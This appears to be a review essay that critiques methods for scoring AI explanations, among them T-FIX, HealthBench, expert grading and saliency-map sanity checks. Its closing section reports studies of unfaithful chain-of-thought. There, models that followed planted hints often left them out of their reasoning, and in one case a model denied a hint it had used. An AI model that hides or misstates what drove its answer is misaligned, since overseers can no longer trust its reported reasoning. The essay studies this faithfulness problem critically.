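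But the maximum can also hide a mistake in the explanation. Suppose a claim reads "a heart rate of 118 shows that the infection has damaged her heart". The evaluator might score it 1 for the inflammation group, because the heart rate is above 90, and 0 for the organ-damage group, because heart rate alone does not show damage. Taking the maximum would give the claim a 1 despite its faulty inference.

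### Omissions and unlisted reasons

FIXScore penalises a method for leaving part of an image out of its groups, but T-FIXscore averages only over the claims in the model's explanation. An explanation consisting only of "her lactate is 4.1 millimoles per litre" has one fully aligned claim and scores 1, even if the record also shows a systolic blood pressure of 80. Deleting the patient's age from the five-claim explanation would raise its score from 0.5 to 0.625. A developer who trained a model to maximise T-FIXscore would probably get short explanations containing only the safest reasons.

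Havaldar and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that an explanation need not cover every criterion, because good ones usually refer to three to five. They measured coverage across the whole data set using entropy, which is high when explanations draw evenly on many criteria. This can show that a model's explanations always use the same few criteria, but it can miss omissions in individual cases. Suppose every patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure, and the explanations mention only lactate for half of the patients and only blood pressure for the rest. If these were the only two criteria, entropy would be at its maximum even though every explanation left out an important sign.

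The argument also leaves room for checking omissions case by case. A patient's record often shows which criteria apply, so an evaluator could count how many of those the explanation mentions. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) uses a score of this kind. It takes the reasons that clinicians gave in a published case report, R, and the reasons in a model's written reasoning, T, and calculates

recall = |R ∩ T| / |R|.

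If the report gives four reasons and the model gives two of them along with ten others, the recall is 0.5. The ten extra reasons do not affect the score because case reports do not always list every reason for a diagnosis, so an extra reason may be sound. The disadvantage is that a model can raise its recall by listing everything that might be relevant, which is the reverse of the problem with T-FIX.

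Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, recommend reporting completeness and correctness separately. They also propose that missing a safety-critical item should limit the total score, however many minor items an answer covers. In one study they review, clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios, and language models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. In another, models covered over two thirds of the items on experts' checklists on average, but coverage was only weakly correlated with accuracy, so high coverage can also mislead.

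*Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise measures how accurate a text's claims are and what share of the relevant facts the text includes, giving more weight to important facts. For sepsis, omitting a blood pressure of 80 would therefore count as a worse error than omitting a slightly raised temperature.

A sound reason that is missing from the criteria also lowers the T-FIX score. For example, the sepsis record includes medications, and one of them might suppress the patient's immune system. A clinician would consider that a good reason to worry about infection, but none of the nine criteria covers it, so the claim would score 0. A discovery that experts had not yet made would score 0 for the same reason. In the five-claim example, the patient's age and her "visible distress" both score 0, although her age is a true but weak reason and the distress is invented. A reader who sees only the final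 score cannot tell which kind of problem lowered it.

The sepsis criteria also describe signs of high risk, but half of the patients in the data set are labeled "not at high risk". An explanation for that label would naturally cite normal readings. In T-FIX's published examples, the evaluator gave 0 to a claim that a patient's platelet count had increased, because the criterion concerns low counts. It also gave 0 to a claim that an object's brightness showed no clear periodicity, because the criterion describes periodic objects. If the evaluator treated "the lactate is normal" the same way, a sensible explanation of why a patient was at low risk could score close to 0.

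### Where the criteria came from

Havaldar and colleagues drafted the criteria with OpenAI's o3 deep research, a language model system that searches the literature and writes reports. They gave it a description of each task and asked for clear, non-overlapping criteria of one sentence each, supported by academic sources. The researchers checked that the sources were reputable and took each list to a specialist for at least two rounds of review. For example, a gastrointestinal surgeon reviewed the surgery criteria, and a lung physician reviewed the sepsis criteria. The specialists could change, remove or replace criteria, but they left about 90% unchanged.

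For their earlier benchmark, Jin and colleagues adopted the principle that expert features should be "designed by experts, for experts". The T-FIX criteria are closer to a literature summary approved by one expert in each field, which still gives them some authority. Clinicians defined the signs of inflammation and the qSOFA test long before T-FIX, and a correct statement of the thresholds is just as useful if a language model wrote it. The experts may have left so many criteria unchanged simply because the drafts were good.

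A specialist's approval is better evidence that the listed criteria are reasonable than that the list is complete. A specialist can easily judge whether "age 65 or over" is right, but it takes more effort to notice that the list omits a weakened immune system. Completeness matters because T-FIX gives a sound but unlisted reason the same score as an invented one. Relying on one specialist per task adds to the problem, because clinicians in the melanoma study often chose different reasons for the same image.

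A ready-made draft can also influence the person reviewing it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations by theme. Workers who saw labels suggested by a language model adopted many of them. They worked no faster than the others but reported more confidence in their answers. When the researchers treated the assisted labels as the correct answers, language models' measured performance rose significantly.

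The same could happen with T-FIX, which uses criteria from one language model to judge the explanations of others. But the workers were not specialists, and choosing themes for a quotation is more subjective than checking a blood-pressure threshold. The study by Schroeder and colleagues is therefore a reason to test for this effect in T-FIX, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

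Frequent edits would not rule out the effect either. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling videos accepted only 24.2% of a model's suggested segments unchanged but deleted none. They mostly adjusted the segments, so the model's suggestions may still have shaped the result.

Some evidence suggests that language models and people write different criteria when they work separately. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written criteria with human ones, including physicians' criteria for judging answers to health questions. When the models had no examples to follow, their criteria shared little wording with the human ones and matched them only moderately in meaning. The task differed from summarising the literature on sepsis, and people working separately would also differ from one another. Even so, the result makes a 90% approval rate weak evidence that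 the specialists would have written the same list themselves.

A review can miss problems with a criterion. For example, one sepsis criterion gives credit for mentioning that doctors ordered blood cultures or broad-spectrum antibiotics within the first two hours. These orders predict sepsis, but they record what the doctors already suspected. They also help define the label, since a patient counts as high-risk only if the record shows fever, organ dysfunction, and either a blood culture or at least two hours of antibiotics. A model that relied on these orders could do well on the benchmark but fail to warn doctors about an infection they had not yet suspected.

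Having specialists write criteria without seeing the draft would directly test how much the draft matters. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes such a comparison for medical notes, in which clinicians and a language model each wrote criteria from the same case materials, and the researchers compared how the two sets ranked the same notes. If both sets of criteria ranked the T-FIX explanations in the same order, where the criteria came from would matter little for comparing models.

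Specialists may also need to revise their criteria after reading explanations. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people's criteria change as they grade a model's outputs, which it calls criteria drift. It compares this to teachers updating a marking scheme when they discover common errors. The T-FIX experts made a similar correction when they asked to judge claims in groups, though this changed the method rather than the list of criteria.

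Developers can at least make the origin of a reference clear. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how language models combine evidence from clinical studies, labels its criteria as the author's drafts until physicians review them. It promises to publish how many criteria the physicians keep, edit and delete, along with new scores. Under T-FIX's instructions for adding a new field, users generate the criteria with a language model and expert review is optional, so a user could produce an "expert alignment" score that no expert had helped to define.

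## Scores of language models and how far to trust them

Havaldar and colleagues used all seven T-FIX tasks to score six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which they accessed in January 2026. GPT-5-mini, one of the six, was also the evaluator. With a plain prompt, which simply asked for a short explanation with the answer, the average T-FIXscores were:

| Model | Mass maps | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion | Gallbladder | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
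|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.901 | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.757 | 0.522 | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.827 | 0.916 | 0.753 | 0.675 | 0.376 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.742 | 0.630 | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.677 | 0.529 | 0.355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.801 | 0.715 | 0.843 | 0.888 | 0.697 | 0.315 | 0.511 |
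| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.836 | 0.668 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.685 | 0.337 | 0.562 |

Havaldar and colleagues write that scores in medicine range from 0.22 to 0.68. Many of the gallbladder scores fall outside that range, reaching 0.772 when Claude Opus 4.5 reasons step by step. Only cardiac arrest and sepsis have consistently low scores.

They take the lower medical scores as a sign that clinical reasoning is harder for language models, but the criteria may explain part of the gap. The politeness list has 19 criteria, and several of them, such as opening with a greeting or asking a question, can be met with a single phrase. Most of the sepsis criteria set a numerical threshold or require several signs together, and all of them describe signs of high risk. Scores on different tasks are therefore not comparable, just as FIXScores on different data sets are not.

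Many of the lost points come from the filter that removes unsupported and irrelevant claims. On average, 76.8% of claims passed it, and the rest automatically scored 0. The mean score across all models, tasks and prompts is 0.67, so rejected claims may account for about 0.23 of the 0.33 gap to a perfect score. If so, the models lost more points for claims that the evaluator found unsupported or irrelevant than for sound observations that experts would not use.

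With the three other prompts, the models had to reason step by step, question and challenge themselves (Socratic prompting), or break the task into smaller questions. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that such prompts sometimes help and sometimes hurt. Averaged over all models and tasks, the plain prompt scored 0.71, step-by-step reasoning 0.70, smaller questions 0.65 and Socratic prompting 0.63. Socratic prompting did worse than the plain prompt in 36 of 42 comparisons, but the models didn't necessarily reason worse. With this prompt, the model has to describe its questions and answers, so some of the few sentences in the explanation are probably about doubts that match no criterion.

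Havaldar and colleagues also suggest that models explain better when they draw on more of the criteria. Their evidence is that explanations of politeness and emotion use the criteria more evenly, as measured by entropy, than explanations of gallbladder surgery and cardiac arrest. But maximum entropy rises with the number of criteria, from log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 for gallbladder surgery to log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 for politeness. Unless they divided entropy by its maximum, some of the pattern comes from the different numbers of criteria.

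### Good explanations of wrong answers

The same models, with the same plain prompt, often gave wrong answers. The first four columns below show the share of correct answers. The gallbladder column shows how well the model's safe and unsafe zones overlapped with the surgeons' (IoU), and the last column shows the mean squared error on the two cosmological quantities the models estimated from each mass map.

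| Model | Supernovae | Emotion | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis | Gallbladder IoU | Mass-map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 23.6% | 32.0% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.1% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 62.4% | 0.149 | 0.048 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.2% | 30.0% | 45.4% | 61.8% | 0.273 | 0.035 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 27.0% | 67.7% | 64.7% | 0.290 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | 28.0% | 40.8% | 59.8% | 0.216 | 0.097 |
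| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2% | 31.0% | 38.5% | 58.8% | 0.201 | 0.081 |
| Random guessing | 7.1% | 3.6% | 50% | 50% | – | – |

GPT-5.2-Pro scored 0.845 for its supernova explanations but misclassified more than three quarters of the objects. Its explanations of mass maps were the most expert-like of any model's, but its predictions had an error of 0.060. The prompt gave the possible ranges of the two quantities it had to predict, 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 1.4. If the true values were spread evenly over those ranges, always guessing the midpoints would give an error of about 0.048, so the model may have done worse than someone who guessed without looking at the maps.

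An explanation can score well in this way because the same evidence often fits several answers. For example, one of the criteria concerns a rapid rise in brightness followed by a slow decline. This pattern is a sound reason to suspect a supernova, but it does not show which kind, and the models had to choose among several.

Havaldar and colleagues tested whether explanations were better aligned when the answers were right. Most of the correlations were small or not statistically significant, and they conclude that alignment and accuracy are largely independent. Their own power calculation supports a weaker conclusion. With 100 cases, a test has an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2 and a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.1. A correlation of 0.2 on every task would have been detected in about half of the tests, so the results are evidence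 against a moderate link on every task, but they are compatible with a weak link, or with a stronger one on some tasks.

Low accuracy makes a link between explanation scores and correctness harder to detect. If explanations of correct answers score half a standard deviation higher than explanations of wrong ones, the correlation is about 0.24 when half the answers are correct. When only 3.6% are correct, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 on supernovae, the correlation falls to about 0.09, which the test would usually miss.

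The sepsis criteria could also hide a link between accuracy and alignment. A model that correctly labels a patient low-risk and cites normal readings may get an alignment score close to 0, while one that wrongly labels the patient high-risk and cites a slight fever and a fast pulse may score well. The sepsis results are consistent with this, since the most accurate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the lowest alignment and the least accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the highest. But their accuracies differ by only six percentage points, which could easily be chance.

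On one task, GPT-5-mini's alignment and accuracy seemed to move together. Its overlap with the surgeons' zones fell from 0.149 with the plain prompt to 0.067 with step-by-step reasoning and below 0.02 with the other two prompts. Its alignment fell from 0.757 to 0.609 and then to just over 0.5. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this pattern, as its overlap stayed between 0.26 and 0.29 while its alignment ranged from 0.546 to 0.772.

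The claim of independence is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. We can safely conclude that a high alignment score is not a reason to believe the answer, and this narrower conclusion matters more to a clinician or an astronomer using these models.

### Checking the evaluator by hand

Every T-FIX score also depends on GPT-5-mini's judgement of what a claim means and whether the case supports it. This may be difficult for a model that misclassified four fifths of the supernovae when it was tested on them, although checking one claim about a graph is easier than classifying the object.

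To test the evaluator, Havaldar and colleagues had two annotators review its work on each of 35 explanations, five per task. The annotators marked each decision as accurate (1), partly accurate (0.5) or wrong (0).

| Stage | Decisions reviewed | Average accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into claims | 35 | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping claims | 295 | 0.871 | 0.402 |
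| Rating groups against criteria | 211 | 0.923 | 0.405 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a share p of the decisions and would agree on a share c by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

If two annotators each accept 90% of the evaluator's decisions and reject 10%, they would agree by chance 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 89% of the time, κ = 0.07/0.18 ≈ 0.39. A kappa near 0.40 can thus occur with high overall agreement. In this example, however, each annotator would reject fewer than half of the decisions the other rejects, so they would often disagree about where the evaluator is wrong, even though both consider it usually right.

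The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning who co-wrote the paper. The specialists had trained them, but they were checking a system they had helped to build. They also saw the evaluator's decisions instead of scoring the explanations from scratch, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful decision. The last two stages, at 0.871 and 0.923, would both be right for roughly 80% of claims if their errors were independent. Havaldar and colleagues' margins of error for the T-FIX scores, mostly 0.01 to 0.03, cover only the choice of cases, not these errors.

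The specialists reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task in interviews. Havaldar and colleagues report that the specialists agreed with most of the ratings, but give no figures. In many of the disagreements they describe, the evaluator was too lenient. It gave full marks to the claim that a decline across all wavelengths supports a type Ia supernova, although many short-lived objects decline in that way, and full marks for solidarity to a "we" that referred to an institution. It also tended to treat neutral or ambiguous comments as emotional. Such leniency would inflate the high scores for supernovae, politeness and emotion. But on mass maps the evaluator was sometimes too strict, giving half marks to a claim about dense structures that the experts considered fully aligned.

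The surgeon noticed that explanations sometimes mentioned tissues that were not in the image. He and the evaluator agreed that "the lower to center-right portion of the image" is no reason to call a region unsafe, because it describes a position on the screen rather than the anatomy. The heart specialist found ratings that were correct for the wrong reasons, and two nearly identical claims about the regularity of a heartbeat. Havaldar and colleagues intended the first stage to merge such repetitions, but it evidently does not always do this.

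### A different evaluator, a different score

Havaldar and colleagues repeated the scoring on three tasks with two other evaluators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores changed a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations on mass maps scored 0.742 with GPT-5-mini as the evaluator, but the same explanations scored 0.485 with Qwen and 0.452 with Flash-Lite. These differences are larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the original table.

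The rankings were steadier, but not as steady as the paper suggests. All three evaluators put the two Claude models at the bottom on mass maps. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro came last with GPT-5-mini as the evaluator, second with Flash-Lite and first with Qwen. Averaging the three tasks gives:

| Model | GPT-5-mini as evaluator | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
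| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

GPT-5-mini came first when it scored its own explanations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first when another Gemini model did the scoring. When the scorer was Qwen, which is unrelated to any of the six models, neither was in the top two. This pattern fits a known bias, though three tasks with such small margins are weak evidence. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, reviews evidence that evaluator models recognise their own text and score it higher, possibly because it is familiar to them. It also describes two small evaluators whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel, so getting the same result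 from a repeated T-FIX run would not show that the result is right. In another study it cites, a panel of small evaluators from different developers followed human ratings more closely than one large evaluator did.

More recent evidence suggests that the form of the criteria matters a lot. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when evaluators mark exam answers against a detailed scheme, the choice of evaluator accounts for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Small, cheap models gave the same marks as expensive ones and did not favour models from their own family. Without the scheme, scores rose and the evaluators agreed less. Nearly all of the scheme's benefit came from having the official answer.

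Language models are less reliable as evaluators when checking detailed requirements in long, complex work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which covers research reports and programming, even leading models made many errors, and weaker ones were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Taking a majority vote over several runs helped, but each additional run helped less.

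T-FIX gives its evaluator a criterion but no official answer. The criterion "lactate of at least 2 millimoles per litre" is precise, but "strong density contrast" in a map of cosmic matter requires much more judgement, which may be why the mass-map scores shifted so much.

### Criteria written for each case

Experts can make the evaluator's task easier by writing separate criteria for every case. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this for 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. A criterion can name a test that the patient needs or a warning that the answer must contain. Because each conversation has its own criteria, HealthBench can score a new model's answers to its existing questions, but not answers to new questions.

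Even with such criteria, physicians often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. Differences between the criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so better wording alone would probably not help much. Cases with missing context or an ambiguous question had 2.55 times the odds of disagreement, while true medical uncertainty made no difference. Filling in the missing details might therefore help, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation.

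GPT-4.1, the usual evaluator for HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, with a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". The F1 for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases given that label that are correct) and recall (the share of cases that should have that label that receive it). Because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scores much higher than that, but its errors are frequent enough to matter for a single answer.

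Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, tried to make the physicians' knowledge reusable. They used a language model's embeddings to cluster the HealthBench criteria for tasks with health data, and condensed the clusters into 29 general criteria, such as not inventing clinical information. Two experts checked 500 of the cluster assignments. Developing the criteria took a few weeks, compared with 11 months for HealthBench, but would have been impossible without the physicians' earlier work. Havaldar and colleagues cite Health-SCORE as an example of criteria tied to single cases, but its 29 criteria are closer to their own.

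Most general criteria apply only to some questions, so the relevant ones have to be selected. Yang and colleagues use a language model to do this for each conversation, and its choices matched the physicians' criteria 83% of the time. When they put the criteria in the prompt to improve a model's answers, GPT-5 scored 0.597 with the selected criteria and 0.486 with all 29. T-FIX does not select criteria for each case, although its evaluator does identify which criteria a claim concerns.

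Yang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's o3 as the evaluator for the original HealthBench criteria. The average on each of five qualities changed by at most 0.012, compared with up to 0.31 in T-FIX. This was an easier test because both evaluators came from OpenAI and scored answers from a single model. Still, the evaluators only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion written for that case. A T-FIX evaluator also splits, filters and groups the claims, and two evaluators can differ at every stage.

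### Experts as graders

The most direct alternative is to have experts grade the models' answers. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to real questions from a counselling forum. Five of them rated each answer, using the same six qualities for every question, including empathy, factual consistency and whether the answer gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. For *EuroExec*, a benchmark from the company Sovrano AI, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions based on real cases, each with a checklist of five to ten requirements. Two experts then graded every answer.

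| Method | Work by experts | New answer to an old case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-FIX | Review of 78 criteria | Automatic | Automatic, within the same task |
| HealthBench | Criteria for 5,000 conversations | Automatic | Needs new criteria |
| Health-SCORE | Review of 29 condensed criteria | Automatic | Automatic |
| CounselBench | 2,000 ratings | Needs new ratings | Needs new ratings |
| EuroExec | 413 checklists and over 4,000 hours of grading | Needs new grading | Needs a new checklist and grading |

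The time needed to grade an answer varies widely. The median rater in CounselBench spent 82 minutes on 20 answers, or about four minutes each. In EuroExec, grading the six models' answers to one question took about five hours, or 50 minutes per answer. Some of that work made the scores more precise than the ranking required. Arnal and colleagues calculate that 100 questions would typically have been enough to separate every model from the next at the 1% significance level.

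EuroExec covers newer models than T-FIX. It counts a question as solved if the answer meets at least 60% of the checklist and averages at least 3 out of 5 on five general qualities. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 51.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 34.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.9%, GLM-5.2 21.1% and Mistral Large 18.4%. Human experts also answered 33 of the questions. Graders who did not know the source of the answers counted 92.4% as solved for the experts, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5.

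That comparison favours the humans. The same people wrote the questions, the checklists and the ideal answers, so they knew what the graders would look for. They also rewrote each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until an automatic test showed that Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the requirements. The results show that leading models omit much of what experienced managers consider essential in these cases, but they overstate the gap on business questions in general.

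Expert grades are not always reliable either. In CounselBench, agreement among raters was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters) between 0.72 and 0.83 on the five qualities for which Li and colleagues report it. In EuroExec, however, the two graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.29 for the general qualities and 0.52 for the checklist, which suggests that specific requirements help people as well as evaluator models. A single grade is weak evidence of the quality of one answer, but averages over hundreds of questions can still rank models consistently.

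Both studies also compared experts with evaluator models. Li and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions as the professionals. Most of the models gave higher ratings than the professionals, and all of them rated every group of answers as low as possible for toxicity, even where professionals had flagged harmful passages. In a second test, clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a specific drug. The best evaluator detected these faults with an F1 of 0.50, although the prompt defined each fault and gave an example. The faults that the evaluators missed are the ones that matter most in a safety check. These evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

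The EuroExec evaluator, DeepSeek v4-Pro, ranked the six models in the same order as the experts. It exaggerated the differences between them on the general qualities, giving Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where experts gave 3.04. On the checklists, it scored every model 1 to 11 percentage points lower than the experts did. Evaluator models can therefore score too high or too low, depending on what they are judging.

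DeepSeek's rankings of the answers to each question also agreed better with an individual expert's (a Kendall correlation of about 0.5) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (about 0.35 to 0.43). Kendall's measure uses only the order of the answers, so DeepSeek's more extreme scores would not raise the correlation, although Arnal and colleagues dismiss the closer agreement as an artefact of those scores. More likely, DeepSeek applies its standard more consistently from one answer to the next than a tired human grader does. That consistency is useful for ranking models, but deciding whether a particular explanation is good enough to act on depends on the experts' absolute judgement, which differed from DeepSeek's.

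## Experiments that plant a known cause

An expert or an evaluator model can judge whether an explanation gives good reasons for an answer, but not whether those reasons produced it. Researchers can check this for at least one cause by planting it themselves. They might stamp a hospital's tag on every X-ray of one class, or add a suggested answer to a question, and confirm that the addition changes the model's output. A complete and faithful explanation would then mention the addition.

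### Heat maps of scrambled networks

A more drastic experiment destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew heat maps for trained image networks, then replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. They redrew the maps after each step to see whether the maps had changed.

Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using any model. An expert's outline of an organ also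 follows edges, so such a map could agree with the expert regardless of what the network had learned.

Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and "gradient times input", kept the visible shape of the object, and a viewer could still make out a bird after several layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

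A four-pixel image shows why the shape remains. Suppose the pixel values are (0, 0, 1, 1), where the last two pixels form a white digit. If the trained network's gradients are (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4), multiplying them by the input gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.4). Random gradients of (−0.6, 0.1, −0.3, 0.7) give (0, 0, −0.3, 0.7). The black background always scores 0, so both maps lie entirely on the digit. A researcher who ignored the signs and marked every nonzero pixel would get an IoU of 1 with an outline of the digit in both cases. The sanctions specialists' agreement with methods that used an all-zero input may have had a similar cause.

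In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, while the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed.

Grad-CAM, which came closest to the radiologists in Saporta and colleagues' comparison, therefore passes both tests. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong place as evidence. Failing is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the task. When pictures contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different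 from those of a random network. In a picture with a single object, an accurate map and a map of the edges may look alike, so the test works better on images where a method could highlight the wrong object.

### A tag the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether an explanation would alert an engineer to a cue she didn't know a model relied on, such as a hospital's tag in knee X-rays used to detect arthritis. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, after adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images in a single class.

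To confirm that a model used the cue, they took images that lacked the cue and that the model had assigned to other classes. They added the cue to these images and counted how many predictions changed to the cue's class. If 90 of 100 changed, the model's spurious score was 0.9. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then gave both kinds of model images with the cue and compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue. Their similarity measure, SSIM, is below 0.005 for unrelated natural images, and they treat anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag include SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image:

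| Images and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, faulty model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, sound model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, faulty model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it. For dogs, the sound model's plain gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more than the faulty model's did. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes, but it does not show that the model relies on the tag. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

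The engineer may also have only images without the tag. On such images, the maps of sound and faulty models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods, so the maps did differ. But she has only one model, so she cannot make this comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that is not in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment, that some explanations can reveal an unknown cue, but it too compares models that have learned the cue with models that have not.

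TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they supplied only clinical concepts, it could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones.

Two hundred people then judged models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

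| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked without a warning, and that with a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model. Their median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Heat maps similarly gave the clinicians little protection from a biased model.

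An expert reference could help here because it lists the sound evidence, so nobody has to guess in advance what unsound evidence a model might use. A heat map centred on a tag would not match any outline of the knee. But the false alarms would remain, and a blur would still go undetected.

### Hints in the question

For language models, researchers usually plant the cause in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to test questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

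This is a narrow test of faithfulness. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that a model's full internal process may be too complex to establish, but researchers can check whether the text describes the influence of a cue they inserted.

The usual procedure starts with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers B. The researchers repeat the question with a hint that points to C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 12 of the 30 acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40%. A few switches may be unrelated to the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer.

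In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints more often, the models' reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model used a hint but wrote that the question contained none.

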